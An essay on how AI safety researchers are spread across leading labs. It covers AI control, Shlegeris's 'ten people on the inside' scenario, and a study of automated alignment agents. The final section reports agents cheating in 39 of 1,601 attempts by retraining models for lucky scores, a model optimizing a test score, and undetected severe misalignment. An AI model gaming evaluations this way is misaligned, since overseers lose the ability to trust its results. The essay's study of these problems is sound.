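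Anthropic has since combined the two ideas. In its *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Claude agents looked for better ways to train a strong model under a weaker one's supervision, and Anthropic says the agents outperformed human researchers. Zhang, Sleight and Benton had described an agent that reduces faults such as sycophancy and political bias with little human help in *A3* (2026), which Zhang worked on in the Anthropic Fellows Program. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested a similar approach on ten faults. They cite Leike and Sutskever's 2023 plans for automating alignment research. Jan Hendrik Kirchner was among the researchers who had left OpenAI's AGI safety work by August 2024.

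The hires probably helped Anthropic pursue this agenda, but the company had considered it before they arrived. In 2022 it published Constitutional AI, a method in which a model checks its own answers against written principles. Similar work also continued at OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

AI control is an example of how an agenda can spread to labs while work on it continues at the nonprofit where it began. Redwood kept working on control after Fabien Roger left for Anthropic, and Google DeepMind later published its own roadmap for control. None of the 80 papers Delaney and colleagues collected had been about control, so the labs took it up quickly after mid-2024.

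Andrea Vallone's move in 2026 might have a similar effect on research into users' emotional dependency, one of the neglected topics, but it is too early to tell whether she will publish on it at Anthropic.

### Methods that spread through publication

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the best example of a safety method that spread far beyond its inventors' employers. People compare a model's answers, and developers train the model to give more of the kind those people prefer. Paul Christiano, Leike, Dario Amodei and Tom Brown helped write an influential 2017 paper on it. None of the four went to Meta, but Meta used more than 1.4 million human comparisons to train its Llama 2-Chat model, according to Chen and colleagues.

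Meta had a commercial reason to copy this method, because it makes chatbots more helpful. A method that makes models safer but slower or less useful would spread less easily, even if its inventors described it clearly. A lab can also keep its best work private. Delaney and colleagues expected this to be common in robustness research, where publishing a defence may help attackers get around it.

Safety policies have also spread. Anthropic and OpenAI published policies for monitoring and responding to dangerous capabilities in 2023, and Google DeepMind followed in 2024. But companies can copy a published policy much more easily than the work needed to follow it.

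It matters little which lab employs a method's inventor if the method spreads as human feedback did. But if someone has to adapt the method to a particular company's models and persuade colleagues to accept it, each lab needs its own safety staff. Much of the argument about Anthropic's share of alignment researchers depends on how much safety work is of each kind.

### The argument over Google DeepMind

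Mark Xu argued in *AI safety researchers might be allocated too heavily to Anthropic* (2024) that everyone concerned about safety should want Google DeepMind to have a strong safety team. He thought DeepMind might build the most capable models because it employs many talented people and Google owns a lot of computing power. He suspected that Anthropic's culture and location had drawn researchers who might have done more good at DeepMind.

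Xu also worried about Anthropic's reliance on rented computers. If Amazon started a serious competitor of its own, it might stop renting Anthropic most of the computing power that Anthropic needed. A safety team that had helped align the leading models would then work at a company that no longer made them. Both this scenario and Xu's view of DeepMind were guesses. Nolan's 2026 account of stalled models and missed deadlines at DeepMind is some evidence against Xu's view of it, although Google's resources could still put DeepMind ahead.

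One person replied to Xu that concentration could be good because strong researchers who work together can learn from one another and get better feedback. Each new colleague might therefore make the others more productive. The same person thought a smaller, less bureaucratic company would be easier to influence.

Another participant hoped to make Anthropic "the one actually good scaling lab". They would believe it had succeeded only if Anthropic publicly explained why existential risk is a hard problem and had explicit plans to call, in at least some circumstances, for governments to stop AI development worldwide for 20 years or more. By this test, adding researchers to Anthropic is useful only if they can change its leaders' decisions as well as publish good work.

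The participants also disagreed about how safety efforts combine. A space shuttle once broke apart because a rubber O-ring failed, though most of its other parts worked. If safety at a lab is like that, one careless decision can undo a good research team's work, and a few extra researchers at a badly run company may accomplish nothing. But safety could also resemble a stack of cheese slices with holes in different places, where each layer stops some of the problems that got through the others. In that case, an extra researcher is useful almost anywhere. The participant who made this comparison added that people who favour the O-ring view should be less keen to work at any of these companies.

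Xu thought the choice between labs mattered less than the choice between a lab and an independent organisation. He warned that after an AI disaster the public might regard everyone who had worked at a lab as corrupted, much as some people regard those who worked for oil companies. Someone objected that Paul Christiano, Geoffrey Irving and Beth Barnes had all gone from labs to respected jobs at nonprofits or government institutes. Xu replied that he meant how people might see them after a disaster, which their careers so far don't show. If a disaster involved Anthropic's models, a large share of the experienced researchers governments might consult would work for the company under investigation.

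### The risks Carlsmith accepted

Carlsmith's post on joining Anthropic lists ways that having so many safety researchers there could do harm. The researchers might come to think alike, and people might become reluctant to criticise Anthropic. The company could have an unhealthy effect on who gains status in the field. Some researchers might be more useful elsewhere, and the field would depend too much on one organisation.

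Carlsmith thinks these are real reasons for safety researchers to consider nonprofits, governments and other AI companies. He joined Anthropic anyway because he expected his particular work, helping to write Claude's constitution, to be notably more valuable there. He also saw some benefit in having many colleagues with similar interests. Beyond that, he wrote that he was "mostly just biting the bullet".

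His reason is a good one for someone with an unusual skill that one company wants. It would be weaker for a researcher who could do much the same work on oversight or interpretability at Google DeepMind. If everyone treats their own case as an exception, the concentration will keep growing even if they all agree that it has drawbacks.

Groupthink is the risk on Carlsmith's list that would most directly affect research agendas, but it is hard to measure. Carlsmith had heard that Anthropic's staff were overconfident about how far the company would put safety ahead of profit, and he planned to judge for himself after he arrived. He formed and published his main views before joining, so he may be in a better position to disagree than a fellow whose first mentor works at Anthropic and whose first job is there.

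### A few safety staff at a careless company

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood gives a reason to spread researchers across labs that does not depend on which lab is ahead. In *Ten people on the inside*, he imagines a company that is rushing to build powerful AI and does little about the danger that its models might work against it. Ten employees take that danger seriously, and he thinks they could reduce the risk substantially by gathering evidence of it, adding safeguards, and trying to make a model trustworthy enough to help with later safety work.

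Because these ten have little influence, their safeguards must use few resources and not make other people's jobs harder. Shlegeris sometimes imagines them having 3% of the company's computing power. Researchers elsewhere could help by developing methods that a small team can use. He thinks that if the careless company is clearly in the lead, more responsible companies should perhaps prioritize this research over making their own models safer.

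Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind doubted that this would work. He thought almost no useful safeguard leaves everyone else's work unaffected, though a system that checks records of the company's own AI use afterwards might come close. He also thought 3% of the computing power was too high an estimate. Ten people would be 1% of a staff of 1,000, and he guessed that a safety team would get perhaps 0.3% of the computing power. He agreed that the team could still do useful work with so little.

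Other critics pointed out that the company could keep the team away from its riskiest projects, stop hiring people who worry about misalignment, or forbid the team to publish evidence of danger. Alex Turner's failed campaign against Google's Pentagon deal shows how little one determined employee may achieve, even at a company with a sizeable safety team. But he was trying to change a major contract, which is much harder than adding a technical safeguard that nobody objects to.

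One person who advises safety staff considering leaving AI companies usually tells them to stay if their company has very few others like them. The adviser did not think this argument applied to Anthropic, where many people would try to put reasonable safeguards in place without one more recruit. Anthropic might still be a good choice for someone who wanted to do research that other companies could use.

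This argument may be even stronger for companies outside the three labs than for Google DeepMind. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute gave failing grades to xAI, the French company Mistral and the Chinese company DeepSeek. A tenth safety researcher at one of them might achieve more than another at DeepMind, provided the company let them do the work.

### How the best split depends on the assumptions

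A simple calculation can show why reasonable people disagree. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 researchers are to work at three labs. The chance that safety work will turn out to matter is 0.4 at Anthropic, 0.3 at Google DeepMind and 0.3 at OpenAI. Suppose also that the value of a safety team grows with the square root of its size, so a team must be four times as large to be twice as valuable. The total value is then:

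0.4 × √(Anthropic's researchers) + 0.3 × √(DeepMind's researchers) + 0.3 × √(OpenAI's researchers)

This total is highest when each lab's headcount is proportional to the square of its weight. The squares are 0.16, 0.09 and 0.09, so the best split gives Anthropic about 47 researchers and the other two about 26.5 each, for a total of 5.83. If Anthropic has 80 and the others have 10 each, the total is 5.48, about 6% lower.

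The table shows how much value several splits lose compared with the best possible one. In the middle column of results, DeepMind, rather than Anthropic, has the weight of 0.4. In the last column, Anthropic has that weight again but returns do not diminish, so the hundredth researcher at a lab adds as much as the first.

| Researchers at Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI | Loss with diminishing returns | Loss if DeepMind has the higher weight | Loss if returns do not diminish |
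|---|---|---|---|
| 47, 26.5, 26.5 | 0% | 3% | 13% |
| One third each | 1% | 1% | 17% |
| 80, 10, 10 | 6% | 16% | 5% |
| 100, 0, 0 | 31% | 49% | 0% |

Xu's case depends mainly on the weight given to each lab. If DeepMind is the most likely to build the models that matter, a split of 80, 10 and 10 loses 16% of the possible value instead of 6%, and without diminishing returns, everyone should go to DeepMind.

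Shlegeris's case depends on diminishing returns. If a team's effect grows with the square root of its size, the first ten researchers at a lab add about 2.4 times as much as the next ten. His critics think ten people may be too few to have any effect at a careless company. If so, only a larger team would be worth sending.

People who favour concentration can reject the square root too. If researchers make one another more productive, a team's value might grow faster than its size, in which case everyone should go to one lab. Supporters of concentration could instead keep the square root but argue that Anthropic gives people better conditions. If each team there were worth 1.5 times as much as an equally large team elsewhere, Anthropic's weight would in effect rise from 0.4 to 0.6. The best split would then be about 67, 17 and 17, and a split of 80, 10 and 10 would lose only about 1%.

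With the original weights and a split of 80, 10 and 10, an extra researcher adds about twice as much at DeepMind or OpenAI as at Anthropic. The imbalance should therefore matter to someone with equally good offers from all three, even though the field loses only 6% because of it.

The real split may be less extreme. McAleese's 2025 estimates put 47% of the three labs' technical safety staff at Anthropic, 35% at DeepMind and 18% at OpenAI. With the original weights, this split would lose less than 1%, and OpenAI would be the lab with too few researchers. Anthropic has probably grown faster than the others since then.

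The calculation treats all safety work as useful only at the lab where it happens. If every result were public and easy to adopt, researchers should go where they would do the best research, which could be Anthropic or a nonprofit.

### Automated researchers and access to models

Headcount would matter less if AI systems could do much of the research. Chen and colleagues tested this on ten faults that researchers can already measure, including deception, sycophancy and obeying harmful requests hidden in a jailbreak. For each fault, four AI agents surveyed earlier research, and five others, running on Claude Opus 4.8, looked for a way to train the fault out of a small, openly available model.

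The five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each chose a method and described it in writing before seeing any results. A separate AI monitor checked the code, and the agent then trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip. The agents could build on one another's results, but they could not copy answers from a more capable model or see the test questions.

Chen and colleagues scored a method by how much of the gap to a perfect score it closed. If a model scored 0.6 on a test before training and 0.8 afterwards, the method closed half of the gap. They combined the results from three to five tests so that a method scored zero overall if even one test showed no improvement.

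According to Anthropic, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the fault. The best methods also helped on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large. But the check for lost abilities was fairly loose. The models got worse at following precise instructions in all ten cases, and Chen and colleagues could not rule out that the drops were due to chance.

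They also asked 28 people with at least a year's experience in technical safety research for ideas on seven of the faults. Each person had up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea every time, after 6.4 hours on average. Giving the agents a human idea to start from made no clear difference.

This comparison favours the agents because the people could not test and improve their ideas, and because the agents' best method was picked from roughly 150 attempts, some of which would have scored well by luck. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on average and the human ideas only 20%. But it also says the agents' best method was just 20% better than the best human one. Chen and colleagues add that researchers at the leading labs might have had better ideas than the people they recruited.

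Even so, the agents were cheap. Each cost about $4 an hour to run, not counting the chips used for training, so running five for 48 hours would cost $960. The human researchers were paid $150 an hour, or $1,200 for eight hours. For problems with good tests, a lab could add many research hours without hiring anyone.

Most of the experiment could be done outside Anthropic. The agents used a Claude model and trained small open models, and Anthropic has released the software that ran the agents. An independent researcher who can pay for the chips could do similar work, which weakens one reason for leaving a nonprofit.

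One part of the study did need inside access to an unfinished model. Claude Sonnet 5 tried to fix all ten faults in an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8, which had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 sets of training examples. The best set closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released.

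The 65% is weaker evidence than the results on small models, where Chen and colleagues used Petri, a tool that puts models through simulated conversations, as an independent check. With Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5 was optimizing the Petri score itself, so it may have found examples that worked especially well on that tool. A model can also do well on such tests and still have a serious fault that nobody thought to look for. Anthropic has said that its audits before release did not reveal the severe misalignment behind its models' cybersecurity incidents.

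People therefore still have to discover new faults, design tests for them, judge research that no test can score, and watch the agents for cheating. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by agents that trained the same model again to try for a lucky score. None of the methods they reported came from cheating, but they warned that an agent that pursued a high score more persistently could be harder to catch.

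Automation could also worsen the groupthink that Carlsmith worries about. For sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods used the same published technique, and for power-seeking, 95% used the same general kind of training. The agents found good versions of familiar ideas. If several labs relied on similar agents, they might all neglect the same alternatives, even with human researchers spread across different companies.

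If later studies confirm these results, access to unfinished models and computing power could matter more than headcount for work on faults that are easy to measure. A safety team of ten at OpenAI or Google DeepMind could then run hundreds of experiments on models that Anthropic's much larger staff cannot access. That would strengthen the case for having some safety researchers at every leading company, as long as each company gave them that access and was willing to use their findings.
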